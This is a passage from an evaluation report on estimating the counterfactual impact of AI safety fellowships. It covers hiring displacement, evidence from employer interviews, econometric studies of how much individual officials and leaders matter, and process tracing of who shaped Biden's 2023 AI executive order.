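The French experiment shows a weakness in near-miss studies of fellowships. Fellows and near-misses often apply for the same jobs, so a fellow who gets one may be the reason a near-miss does not. The gap between the two groups would then overstate Δp, as the 2.5-point gap did in France. AI safety does differ from the French graduate job market in important ways, since a research fellowship trains people for months, whereas the French agencies mainly helped them search, and some fellows start organisations that create new posts. Evaluators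 could not easily copy the French design, because AI safety does not have 235 separate labour markets.

### Whether people or posts are scarce

People in effective altruism have argued about this for years. In surveys in 2017 and 2018, the typical leader of an effective altruism organisation said they would give up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. This suggests that good people were very hard to replace. Yet the same organisations were hiring only about 30 to 50 people a year in total, and they kept turning down good applicants. In *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an applicant described the toll of repeated rejections and said they knew several similarly qualified people in the same position.

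80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value on their previous hire* (2018) tries to reconcile the two. Organisations that hire quickly have trouble coordinating and must spend time on training and building relationships, so an employer can value its current staff highly and still not want ten more. The survey question also concerns the loss of someone the organisation has already trained, and paying for a new search. It therefore doesn't measure replaceability at the time of hiring, when the employer hasn't trained any of the finalists.

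A commenter raised the same objection to 80,000 Hours' figures, asking why it did not count only the improvement over the next-best candidate when someone it had advised took a job at an effective altruism organisation. Staff replied that these organisations were so short of talent that an additional person could have a large impact even after allowing for replacement. That is plausible if the displaced candidate also finds useful work, but a leader's valuation of existing staff cannot establish it.

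The best recent evidence on AI safety employers comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship and interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The main shortage they described was of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organisations with money to spend hire few juniors and choose those who need the least help. Some larger organisations had room for more staff but could not hire them because of internal headcount limits.

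If a shortage of supervisors limits how many juniors can be hired, a junior fellow who gets a job has probably taken a place that another junior would have filled. A fellow who can supervise adds much more. If a senior researcher can mentor three people, for example, hiring one more senior researcher fills a post that might have stayed empty and makes room for three juniors. A placement rate would count the junior and the senior researcher equally.

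MATS Research described its report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and fewer of the interviews concerned governance. It supplies fellows to these employers, so it has good access to them but also a stake in what they need. Its interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI takes over more of it. If they are right, today's juniors will become easier to replace.

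Żurek reached a similar view from posts and documents she collected in April 2026. She found a strong supply of junior researchers, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish research programmes that year, but shortages of research managers, senior operations staff and grantmakers. Only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. Citizenship rules, security clearances and location also limit who can take many government jobs.

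These shortages can be hard to see when many people apply. Żurek heard that many generalist jobs attract hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the employer's requirements. For such a job, there may be two qualified people and then a steep drop, whereas the bell-curve model would put the runner-up close behind the winner. However, her review relies heavily on material from MATS, so it does not independently confirm the interviews. She had also been in the field for only four months and found almost no public information on what governance organisations need.

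80,000 Hours reported 15 headhunting placements for 2025, in which the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate. These provide some evidence about individual hires, though 80,000 Hours acknowledged that in headhunting it is hard to establish firmly what would have happened otherwise. Even if the employer would have hired nobody else, the recruit may have left another AI safety job vacant.

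Such cases are also uncommon. Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which its search had made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. There may have been others it didn't hear about. After automating much of the work, it said the main limit on its headhunting was the number of impactful roles. That suggests there were fewer roles than candidates it could suggest, though not necessarily fewer roles than people who could do them well.

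### What to ask employers

An employer who has just made a hire can often say who came second. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the successful candidate had never applied. A slightly longer set of questions would cover each part of the formula:

- Was there another candidate to whom you would have offered the job, and how did the two compare?
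- If not, would you have advertised again, changed the job or left it empty, and for how long?
- Would this job have existed if you had not met this candidate?
- May an evaluator contact the runner-up in a year to find out what they are doing?

Managers could rank the finalists before making an offer, because after working with someone for two years they may no longer be able to imagine having chosen anyone else. Recording the ranking early would also stop them from rating the successful candidate more highly simply because they chose that person. The evaluator should not ask whether the programme was useful until the end, if at all, since employers may want to support a programme that sends them recruits.

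Suppose a cohort puts 12 additional participants into relevant roles, and employers report that they would have filled ten of the posts anyway. The cohort has directly filled only two posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. If four of the ten displaced candidates then take other relevant posts that would have stayed empty, the total rises to six. The other six either leave the field or take posts that would have gone to someone else. Employers may also have made better or faster hires for the ten posts they would have filled anyway, so an evaluator should not value those placements at zero.

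Employers' answers are still guesses, but declined offers can be used to test them. When a first-choice candidate turns down a job, the employer has to do what it would have done without that person. An evaluator could ask employers before each offer what they would do if the candidate refused, then compare their answers with what they did after a refusal. If employers said they would leave the post empty but usually hired the runner-up within a month, other employers' claims that their recruits were irreplaceable would deserve less weight. The correction would be rough because candidates who decline may be unusually strong, since the strongest have the most offers.

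### Vacancies and repeat advertising

Hiring records can show how long posts stay empty without anyone having to guess what would have happened otherwise. Thomas-Walters proposed collecting the length of vacancies, the share of posts that employers advertise again, the number of applicants per hire for each type of role, and the reasons managers give for failed searches.

These records would be most useful for comparing types of job. If employers fill junior research posts within six weeks but take nine months and two rounds of advertising to find a head of operations, w is probably much larger for the operations post. A programme that trains operations staff could then add more per placement than one that trains junior researchers, even if the second places a larger share of its trainees. If vacancies for a role filled faster after programmes began training people for it, that would be some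 evidence that the programmes were adding to the supply, although higher pay or a fall in demand could have the same effect.

A post may stay vacant for a long time even when suitable people are available, because the employer offers too little money, moves slowly, or prefers an empty post to a merely good candidate. There can also be a shortage when vacancies are short. Żurek suggested that when an organisation cannot find a new leader, one of its researchers may take over out of duty, so outsiders never see the shortage. An organisation with nobody to supervise a junior may never advertise the post.

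Many AI safety jobs are also new, which makes comparison harder. A commenter on the audit pointed out that universities can compare their graduates with earlier ones who entered established jobs, whereas AI safety employers may still be creating posts when fellows finish. It is then unclear whether the programme helped a fellow get a post or helped create it. Vacancy records cannot resolve this, because a job designed around one person may never have been vacant.

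### The value of screening and faster hiring

Programmes may help employers even if they do not increase the number of people hired. Readers of the audit argued that employers learn something about a candidate from their admission to a competitive fellowship, which saves time and effort. Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service and suggested asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person.

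Better information about candidates can also improve the employer's choice. In the bell-curve model, an employer choosing among 10 candidates, with a correlation of 0.4 between its ranking and their performance, hires someone 0.62 standard deviations above average. If a mentor's months of observation raised the correlation to 0.6, the expected hire would be 0.92 above average. That gain of 0.3 is far larger than the gain from adding one more ordinary candidate, and it requires no extra people in the field.

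The MATS interviews support the idea that employers need this information. Hiring managers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a reference from someone whose judgement they trusted. Some wanted mentors to complete a standard evaluation of each fellow. Others proposed four-week work trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. But some found that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether someone could work independently.

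A credential can also redistribute jobs without helping employers choose better. If employers prefer fellows only because the fellowship is famous, equally good applicants who did not attend will lose out. Programmes could test this by giving employers a detailed mentor evaluation for a randomly chosen half of their fellows, with everyone's consent. If the evaluations help, managers should decide faster on those fellows, and the ones they hire should perform better a year later than fellows hired without an evaluation.

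If a post would otherwise be empty, filling it three months sooner gains three months of the recruit's work, minus whatever the recruit would have done in that time. But a participant can find work sooner without any employer filling a post sooner. Crépon and colleagues calculated that, ignoring displacement, the French programme cost about €10,000 for each job found, on average, four months earlier. Once they allowed for the people displaced, their estimate of the net gain in jobs was no longer positive.

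## How much individuals change the decisions of their organisations

Hiring a better candidate helps only if the person in the post affects what the organisation does. A ministry might reach the same decision whoever writes the briefing, because its budget, lawyers and minister's promises leave it few other options. In that case, d in the formula for the whole chain would be close to zero, however good the fellow was.

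Economists have estimated how much individuals matter by studying leaders who left for reasons unrelated to their performance, and by following people who move from one organisation to another. We can't learn this by comparing successful and unsuccessful organisations, because able people may choose to work where things already go well, and a failing organisation may dismiss someone who was not to blame.

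### Leaders who died in office

Leaders tend to lose elections during a slump, so a recovery under the next leader might have happened anyway. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem by studying national leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents. They found 77 such deaths across 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, and had enough data to study 57. They left out assassinations, because the unrest behind an assassination may also affect the economy.

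For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, excluding the year of the death itself. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. But a good leader can also die and leave a bad one in charge, and across all 57 deaths the average change was almost exactly zero. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. Their measure, J, divides the variance of the changes they observed by the variance they would expect if leaders made no difference:

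**J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ) ÷ σ²**

- T is the number of years in each period.
- θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better.
- ρ is the correlation between the quality of a leader and that of their successor.
- σ is the standard deviation of the ordinary ups and downs in annual growth.

J was 1.31. With T = 5, σ = 6 percentage points and ρ = 0, this makes θ about 1.5 percentage points a year. A country that grew 1.5 percentage points a year faster for ten years would end up about 16% richer than it otherwise would have been.

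The test detects only differences between one holder of an office and the next, which is also what d measures. If every leader's successor were just like them, ρ and J in the formula would both be 1, even if leaders had enormous power.

The evidence for an effect is moderately strong. If leaders made no difference, chance would produce a J this large about 6% of the time. A second test, which ranks each change against changes in other years in the same country, gave a figure of 2%. When Jones and Olken pretended that the leaders had died five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should.

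Almost all of the effect of leaders on growth came from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better raised growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the study detected an effect only for those who ruled without political parties, and that effect was strong. These groups are too small to rule out that democratic leaders affect growth. But the pattern suggests that institutions limit what one person can change, which matters for a fellowship such as Horizon that places people in a democratic government.

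Growth is also a demanding test, since a leader can change an important policy without moving the whole economy. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found no persuasive evidence of changes in public spending or trade. They also found no unusual changes in armed conflict, though conflicts are so rare that the study could have missed an effect. War is the closest of these outcomes to a grand challenge, so the study leaves open whether individual leaders change the kind of outcome that matters most here.

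Someone with less power overall may still have a lot of control over one subject. Jones and Olken cite research by Christina and David Romer that linked different heads of the US Federal Reserve to different monetary policies. An official with similar authority over testing AI systems might affect AI policy more than a president with many other concerns.

Leaders matter in general, but it is hard to tell which ones did well. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to growth, and found that few of the estimates were statistically significant. Growth varies too much from year to year for a single term of office to reveal much about the leader. If a programme's former fellow became prime minister, national results alone would probably not show whether she had governed well.

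### People who move between organisations

Below the level of national leaders, there are far more people to study and their work is easier to measure. Researchers usually start from the equation

**y = α + ψ + βX + e**

Here y is the result of a piece of work, α is the effect of the person who did it, ψ is the effect of their organisation, X is other factors that affect the result, such as the type of task, and e is everything else.

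The equation can separate α from ψ only if some people move between organisations. Suppose Anna's agency handles 80% of its cases well and Boris's agency handles 60% well. If neither has worked anywhere else, the 20-point gap could come from the people, the agencies or both. Suppose Anna then replaces Boris, and his old agency improves from 60% to 75%. Anna is therefore 15 points better than Boris, and her old agency is 5 points better than his.

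This works if the reasons people move would not have changed the results anyway. If Anna had arrived just as Boris's agency was recovering from a bad year, she would get credit for the recovery. Researchers can check whether results were already improving before the move. They can also check whether replacing a weak person with a strong one helps about as much as the reverse hurts. If people mostly moved to jobs that suited them unusually well, the gains would be larger than the losses.

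Even when moves are as good as random, having few of them makes individuals look more important than they are. If Boris's old agency happened to have a bad month after Anna arrived and reached only 65%, we would conclude that she was 5 points better than Boris and that her old agency was 15 points better than his. With many moves such accidents average out. With only one or two per person, they make some people look much better or worse than they are, so estimates of α vary much more than people really do. The errors also go in opposite directions, because when we underrate a person we overrate the organisation they left by the same amount, and vice versa. As a result, good people appear to work for bad organisations even when they don't.

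### Buying boots and medicines in Russia

*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) applied this method to 11 million purchases of standard goods by Russian schools, hospitals, ministries and other public bodies. The officials' main task was to pay as little as possible, so the outcome measured was the price paid for closely similar items. The data covered almost 38,000 officials, who had worked with more than five organisations each on average.

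When an organisation switched from an official in the quarter of officials who paid the highest prices to one in the quarter who paid the lowest, the prices it paid fell by about 18%. Prices had not been falling before the switch, and they rose by a similar amount when organisations switched in the other direction. Officials who paid less also tended to have fewer delays, cost overruns and other problems with their contracts, so they were not simply buying from unreliable suppliers.

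Best and colleagues estimate that officials and organisations account for 39% of the variation in prices. This figure is a ratio of standard deviations. The more usual measure, the share of variance, is about 15%. Officials account for roughly 4 percentage points of that and organisations for 7, and the rest arises because better officials tended to work for better organisations.

How much belongs to the officials depends heavily on how the researchers corrected for luck:

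| Method | Officials (standard deviation) | Organisations (standard deviation) | Correlation between the two | Both together (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.788 | 0.927 | −0.72 | 0.655 |
| Split sample | 0.834 | 0.976 | −0.56 | 0.661 |
| Covariance shrinkage | 0.263 | 0.338 | 0.31 | 0.489 |

The split-sample method estimates every effect twice, on two random halves of the data, and keeps only the variation that the halves share. Covariance shrinkage pulls uncertain estimates towards the average and allows for offsetting errors in the estimates for people and organisations. Best and colleagues prefer covariance shrinkage because it gives a more plausible correlation. This method cuts the variance they attribute to officials to a ninth of the uncorrected figure, but changes the combined effect much less. The study is therefore good evidence that the people and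 organisations in charge of buying make a difference, but weaker evidence about how much of that difference is due to each.

The effective officials seem to have succeeded mainly by getting more firms to bid. By contrast, an official buying winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov disqualified a firm because its application did not give the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid almost the maximum price. Best and colleagues estimate that raising the least effective quarter of officials to the 75th percentile would save the state 4.6% of its procurement spending.

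Changing the rules can achieve some of the same savings. For certain goods, Russia paid firms only 85% of their winning bid if they offered foreign-made products. This lowered prices by 12% where the least effective quarter of officials applied it, but by only 0.7% where the most effective quarter did. In the researchers' model, the rule encouraged Russian firms to bid in auctions that less effective officials had made unattractive. A funder comparing ways to improve decisions could also consider whether a better procedure would make an office depend less on who works there.

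### Managers in Italy, Britain and Chile

A manager has to get results from other people, which is closer to what senior officials do. *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector* (Fenizia, 2022) found that in Italy's social security agency, a manager one standard deviation better raised an office's productivity by 10%. Productivity was the number of claims for pensions, unemployment benefits and other payments that an office processed per worker, with more weight on claims that should take longer.

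Fenizia followed 851 managers across 494 offices between 2011 and 2017, and about a quarter of the managers moved. An anti-corruption law required managers in the main offices to move every five years, which limited their freedom to pick offices that were about to improve. After correcting for the small number of moves, she found that managers explained about 9% of the variance in productivity, while lasting differences between offices explained about three times as much.

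The managers had little formal power over staffing because they could rarely dismiss anyone and a hiring freeze was in force. Most of the gain came from older workers who retired when a better manager took over. The office then handled its claims with fewer people, without becoming slower or less accurate. This shows that someone can change a tightly constrained organisation, but processing pensions with fewer staff does not necessarily mean that an office has become better at difficult judgements.

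Fenizia also found that managers who did well in one office generally did well in others. This is encouraging for a programme that cannot predict where its alumni will work, though all these offices did the same kind of work. The agency tended to have its best managers in its least productive offices. Fenizia calculated that moving the best managers to the largest and most productive offices would raise total output by at least 6.9% without training or recruiting anyone.

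Results from hospitals are mixed. Janke and colleagues, cited by Fenizia, found that chief executives of large public hospitals in Britain could not systematically improve an overall measure of performance. *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle, 2025) found that hospital deaths in Chile fell by 8% after the government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for chief executives. A change in the mix of patients did not explain the fall.

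The two findings could both be right. If British hospitals all chose similar people, replacing one chief executive with another would change little. The Chilean reform changed the kind of person who got the job, replacing doctors who had no management training with executives who had studied management, and the improvement came from hospitals that recruited better executives. This gives some support to the idea that trained people make better decisions. But the reform changed pay and recruitment together, and people who choose to study management may differ from those who don't, so we can't tell how much the training itself contributed.

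Good people also have to stay in their organisations. In 2014 Italy capped the salaries of its top public managers. *Salary Caps for Public Managers and Public Sector Performance* (Di Porto, Dustmann and colleagues, 2025) found that managers subject to the cap became 10 percentage points more likely to move to the private sector, and that the most productive were especially likely to go. More of their colleagues left too. The paper estimates that the cap reduced the productivity of public management by about 2% and saved only 0.1% of the cost of public employment. If the ablest alumni of an AI policy fellowship are also the first to leave government for better-paid work, those who remain will affect decisions less than the full cohort would have.

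### Advisers and staff

Fellowships seldom put anyone in charge of an office. Their alumni are more likely to brief a legislator, draft a consultation response or advise a head of department, so studies of political staff are more relevant.

In 2017 the political scientists Jacob Montgomery and Brendan Nyhan studied senior staff who moved between members' offices in the US House of Representatives. Members who had employed the same staff were more alike in how they voted and how effectively they advanced legislation than would be expected from their other similarities. In 2020 Jesse Crosson and co-authors reported that members with more experienced legislative staff tended to be more effective lawmakers.

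Both results fit the idea that staff influence what politicians do, but neither is as convincing as a study of sudden deaths. A member may hire from the office of a colleague she already agrees with. Experienced staff can choose whom to work for, and may prefer members whose bills have a good chance of passing. Similar voting also doesn't show whether shared staff made anyone's decisions better.

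An adviser will usually affect a decision less than the person who makes it. Suppose good advice would raise the chance of a good decision by ten percentage points if the minister followed it, and the minister follows it in three cases out of ten. The advice then raises the chance by three points on average. If someone else in the office would have given the same advice half the time, having this particular adviser raises it by 1.5 points.

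A policy fellowship could test its own effect if more offices wanted a fellow than it could supply. Fellows and offices could agree on acceptable matches, and the fellowship could then draw lots to decide which offices received someone. Evaluators could later compare what the offices did, such as whether they proposed amendments to an AI bill or changed a draft after expert criticism. The main obstacle, as with lotteries among applicants, is sample size. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 35% would take about 170 offices in each group. Offices that lost the draw would also need to use equivalent funding to hire someone else. Otherwise the study would measure the benefit of an extra staff member, which any competent recruit might provide.

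### From routine work to rare decisions

These studies can at least suggest a plausible size for d. Suppose individuals account for 9% of the variation in how well decisions turn out, as managers did for productivity in Italy, and an average office-holder's decisions go well half the time. If outcomes follow a bell curve, an office-holder one standard deviation better than average would get a good result about 62% of the time.

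A programme rarely makes that much difference to who holds a post. In the earlier model of hiring, an employer who chose fairly accurately among ten candidates got someone about 0.27 standard deviations better than the runner-up. If candidates differ as much as the managers did, that gap raises the chance of a good decision by about three percentage points. If we instead use the 4% share for Russian officials, the increase is about two percentage points.

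If the effect in the invented cohort of 60 were three points instead of the assumed five, the expected number of additional good results would fall from 0.18 to about 0.11. The three-point estimate is for someone who makes the decision, so an adviser's effect would probably be smaller. A programme whose fellows are much better than the other candidates could have a larger effect.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a decision nobody has faced before. Russian officials who ran more auctions and specialised in particular products got lower prices, which suggests part of their skill came from practice. Nobody can practise a first negotiation over superintelligence in the same way, so the gap between a well-prepared person and an ordinary one might be smaller. But it might be larger if most people struggle without a routine to follow and a few have thought about the problem for years.

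It is also harder to say what counts as a good decision about AI. The Russian state wanted low prices and the Italian agency wanted claims processed, but officials may disagree about whether to delay a powerful AI system. Individuals can therefore change an outcome through their aims as well as their competence. In Mozambique, Samora Machel set up a one-party communist state and nationalised private land, and the economy shrank by an average of 7.7% a year. After he died in a plane crash in 1986, his successor moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels, and growth averaged 2.4% a year. Dickens's doubt about Horizon's fellows was also about their aims, not their ability.

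Seniority limits the comparison too. The average manager in the Italian study was 54 and had spent 27 years in the civil service. A fellow who is 25 in 2026 will reach that age in 2055, 17 years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. Some people will rise much faster, especially in a new field, but the evidence on staff is a better guide for most recent fellows than the evidence on managers or heads of state.

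Time pressure could make a few individuals matter much more. Jones and Olken found the largest effects where leaders faced the fewest constraints, and an emergency can remove constraints in a democracy too, because there is no time for hearings, consultations or a second opinion. But an emergency also reduces the number of people involved. If a decision that normally passes through 50 officials falls to five, each of those five may have far more influence than usual, while the other 45, probably including most recent fellows, have none.

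## Tracing a decision to a person and dividing the credit

Studies of purchasing officers and heads of state show how much individuals matter on average, but not whether a former fellow's memo changed a clause of an AI law, which is the kind of success the people running a policy fellowship would most like to report. To check such a claim, an evaluator has to start from the decision and work back through drafts, emails and interviews to the people who shaped it. Often several people shaped it, and they may have come through different programmes, so the evaluator also needs a rule for dividing the credit.

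### Testing rival explanations

Political scientists call this kind of investigation process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as a systematic search for evidence that helps decide between competing explanations of an event.

Collier puts careful description first, because nobody can explain a sequence of events without knowing what happened at each step. One of his examples is Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons again after the Second World War. She argued that horror at the first bombs had created a taboo, so she had to establish that people were horrified, how widely, and whether their horror amounted to a taboo. For a clause in a law, the equivalent is a dated series of drafts showing when the clause appeared and how it changed.

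The evaluator then lists the rival explanations. Suppose a former fellow says her memo caused a government to make AI companies report serious accidents. The minister might have promised the rule already, an industry group might have proposed it, or the drafters might have copied it from another country. Before opening the files, the evaluator writes down what evidence to expect if each explanation is true, because someone who reads the files first can easily persuade themselves that their favourite explanation predicted whatever they found. If the minister had already promised the rule, a speech or letter older than the memo should mention it, and if the drafters copied a foreign law, the wording should follow that law closely.

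Rival explanations can also be true together, as Collier acknowledged in a 2019 addendum. The minister might have wanted a reporting rule for years but still needed the memo to make it workable.

Evidence can test an explanation in four ways:

- A straw-in-the-wind test gives weak evidence either way. The fellow may have met the drafters in the month before the clause appeared, but so did many other people.
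- A hoop test is one the explanation has to pass. If the memo arrived after the clause was already in the draft, it did not cause the clause. Passing proves little, because many other memos arrived in time.
- A smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation that passes, but a true explanation can easily fail it. The clause might repeat an odd phrase from the memo.
- A doubly decisive test settles the question whatever the result. With every draft and email, an evaluator could see whether the drafter had copied the clause from the memo.

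BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods, warns that evaluators rarely have doubly decisive evidence. The political scientist James Mahoney points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straw-in-the-wind tests when there is serious doubt about them, as there would be if nobody could say when the memo arrived.

### Turning a test into a probability

Collier advised against treating the four categories rigidly, and other researchers have since replaced them with a continuous scale based on Bayes' rule. If p is the probability of an explanation before the evaluator sees the evidence, and the evidence is L times likelier if the explanation is true than if it is false, the new probability P is given by

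**P ÷ (1 − P) = L × p ÷ (1 − p)**

Suppose the evaluator starts with a probability of 0.2 that the memo caused the clause, then finds one of the memo's odd phrases in the clause. If the phrase is ten times more likely to appear there when the memo caused the clause than when it didn't, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, and the probability becomes 2.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.71.

The same rule works for all four tests. These examples also start from 0.2 and use invented likelihoods:

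| Test | Chance of the evidence if the memo caused the clause | Chance if it did not | Probability if the test is passed | Probability if it is failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The result depends on the starting probability, which is a judgement. A sceptic who started at 0.05 would reach only 0.34 after finding the odd phrase. A second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise the evaluator's 0.71 to 0.96, but only if it were independent of the first. If two officials both say the memo was decisive, but one is repeating what the other told him, their statements count as one piece of evidence.

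The fellow may also have been replaceable. If there is an even chance that another person in her post would have written much the same memo, the probability that she made the difference falls further, from 0.71 to about 0.36.

### Contribution analysis

Many advisers spend two years answering questions, correcting drafts and introducing officials to experts. They never write a decisive memo, and no single document would show whether their work mattered. The evaluator John Mayne developed a looser method, called contribution analysis, for programmes whose influence is this diffuse.

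The evaluator first sets out how the programme should lead to the outcome, what that assumes, and what else could have caused the outcome. They gather the existing evidence for each step and write an account of what the programme probably contributed. Then they collect more evidence on the weakest points of the account and revise it. They can reasonably conclude that the programme contributed if it ran as planned, the expected steps followed, and other influences do not explain the outcome on their own.

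This is cheaper than process tracing and better suited to slow, diffuse influence. But it doesn't estimate what would have happened otherwise, and a sympathetic evaluator could find that almost anyone who worked on a law contributed to it. Process tracing is a better check when a programme claims that one of its alumni caused a particular clause.

### Who shaped Biden's AI order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, shows how hard it is to trace a decision to a person and divide the credit. Section 4 required companies to tell the government about the training and safety testing of their most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is about 318 times the computation used to train GPT-3, a model from 2020, according to *The AI Executive Order*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

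Accounts differ on who shaped the section. In December 2023, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a large research organisation, had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Senator Ted Cruz set out both accounts in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz strongly opposed the order and accused RAND of playing down its role.

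For an evaluator, though, making the first recommendation may matter more than writing the draft. If the White House had already decided on a reporting rule, someone else could probably have worded it. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative website, an AI researcher drew a similar distinction, telling Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance because it was the "initial recommender" of key provisions.

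*The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a press profile, instead centres on Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. Biden and his chief of staff had put Reed in charge of AI strategy. Reed was already worried about AI in spring 2023, and invited three outside experts to the White House, including the former Google design ethicist Tristan Harris.

An evaluator could compare three explanations of the reporting rule:

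| Explanation | What we would expect to find | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| RAND proposed the rule, and the order would not have included it otherwise | A RAND proposal older than any White House draft containing the rule, and no similar proposal under discussion | RAND says it made initial recommendations for some provisions |
| The White House wanted the rule, and RAND helped to write it | A request to RAND that already mentions reporting | Reed was in charge of the strategy, and Politico reported that RAND supplied drafts |
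| The idea was already common, and someone else would have supplied it | Similar proposals from other people before the order | Scholars and AI companies also supported such thresholds |

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) reports the support from scholars and companies, but it appeared a year after the order, so some of that support may have come too late to influence the White House.

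RAND passes one hoop test, because by its own account it was involved before Biden signed the order. Cruz's evidence is close to a straw in the wind, though it looks stronger. He said the order adopted all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made in Senate testimony six weeks before the signing. If the ideas were already common, the order might have included them without RAND. If RAND staff had already seen or written parts of the draft, Alstott may have been recommending what he knew the White House was planning. Cruz also looked at only one piece of testimony. It would be fairer to list every AI recommendation RAND made that year and count how many the order left out.

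Cruz, Liberty Nation and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) all relied on Politico, so an evaluator should not treat them as independent evidence. The evidence for the government's reason for the threshold is also indirect. Someone at a briefing told *Time* that an official said the rule should exclude current models and cover the next generation, and Morrison Foerster cites the *Time* report. This account suggests that somebody chose the number deliberately, but it doesn't identify that person.

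Crediting one person is harder still. According to the official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), Matheny led White House policy on technology and national security before he joined RAND in July 2022. He left government more than a year before the order, so he could have influenced it only from outside or through his earlier work. A RAND spokesperson has said he had "no role" in crafting it, though RAND's staff could still have had a large one.

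On this evidence, RAND very probably helped to write Section 4, but we can't tell whether the section would have been much different without RAND's help. A dated RAND draft and the White House drafts from just before and after it would do more to settle the question than many more newspaper articles.

Even a clear answer would not show that the clause was good. According to KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous*, people who wrote such thresholds admitted they were an imperfect starting point, and the investor Ben Horowitz worried that the thresholds could apply to a model capable of curing cancer. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its reporting rule had little time to produce any benefit.

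### What confidentiality hides

Evaluators rarely see the documents they need in time for an evaluation to be useful. Almost a year after the order, Cruz was still asking RAND to explain its role in detail and name every employee, fellow and consultant who had worked on the order. The Horizon fellowship had placed some fellows at RAND, and Matheny sat on Horizon's board. Without the names Cruz requested, an outsider can't tell whether any Horizon fellow worked on Section 4, let alone whether one changed it.

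Some records become public only years later. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), published nearly four years after Matheny left government, used records released under freedom of information law to show how Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan into the White House. Both had come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The article gives good evidence of how Buchanan got the post, but much less evidence of what would have happened to AI policy without him. Buchanan said he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

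Drafts and private advice may take longer to obtain. Under US law, the public generally cannot request White House records until five years after a president leaves office, and a president can restrict access to confidential advice for up to 12 years. Advice from Biden's advisers could therefore stay restricted until January 2037, a year before Ord's median date for transformative AI.

Interviews are quicker, but people have reasons to slant their answers. A research organisation may emphasise its influence on a law to funders, then play it down when a senator accuses it of having too much. Former officials may prefer to credit the president's own staff with the idea. An evaluator could interview the people involved separately, ask each for dates and documents before asking who mattered most, and promise not to publish names. This would help the evaluator reach a better answer, but readers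 could not check it.

### Failures and decisions that never came up

Evaluators usually start from a success, such as a new law, because it gives them something to trace. Suppose a programme's alumni write 200 policy memos and governments later adopt the main idea in ten of them. If governments also adopt 5% of comparable proposals from other people, we would expect ten adoptions even if the programme had no special influence. A report on only those ten memos would still make the programme look influential.

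Studying a random sample of all 200 memos would correct much of this bias. It would also give evaluators a better starting probability than a guess of 0.2. Alumni would have to record their recommendations when they made them, since people tend to forget the ones that went nowhere.

A decision not to act can be as important as a new law. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played a key role in lobbying Trump not to sign an order in May 2026. A search through signed orders would miss their influence, which may have been large. It would also miss the work of an adviser who had spent months on the unsigned order, however good that work was.

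Some influence leaves even less evidence. One official may talk a colleague out of a bad proposal before anyone writes it down, and another may prepare well for a crisis that never comes. Neither will appear in a collection of successful cases, although a programme might reasonably want to produce more people like them.

### When two programmes claim the same placement

Even when an evaluator knows who mattered, adding up the credit can count the same result more than once. Suppose someone takes a course and then a fellowship, and would not have her current job if she had missed either one. Each programme then has a counterfactual effect of one placement. As with alumni who attended several fellowships, the programmes can claim two placements between them, although only one person has a job.

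A program that reports only its own costs can mislead a funder about the total cost of a placement. If the course costs $10,000 per person and the fellowship $30,000, the fellowship may report that it achieves a placement for $30,000, but a funder paying for both spends $40,000. If another route into the same kind of job costs $35,000 in total, the funder should choose that instead.

The opposite happens if either the course or the fellowship alone would have been enough to place her. Removing just one would not change the outcome, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero. A funder who concluded that both were useless and closed them would lose the placement.

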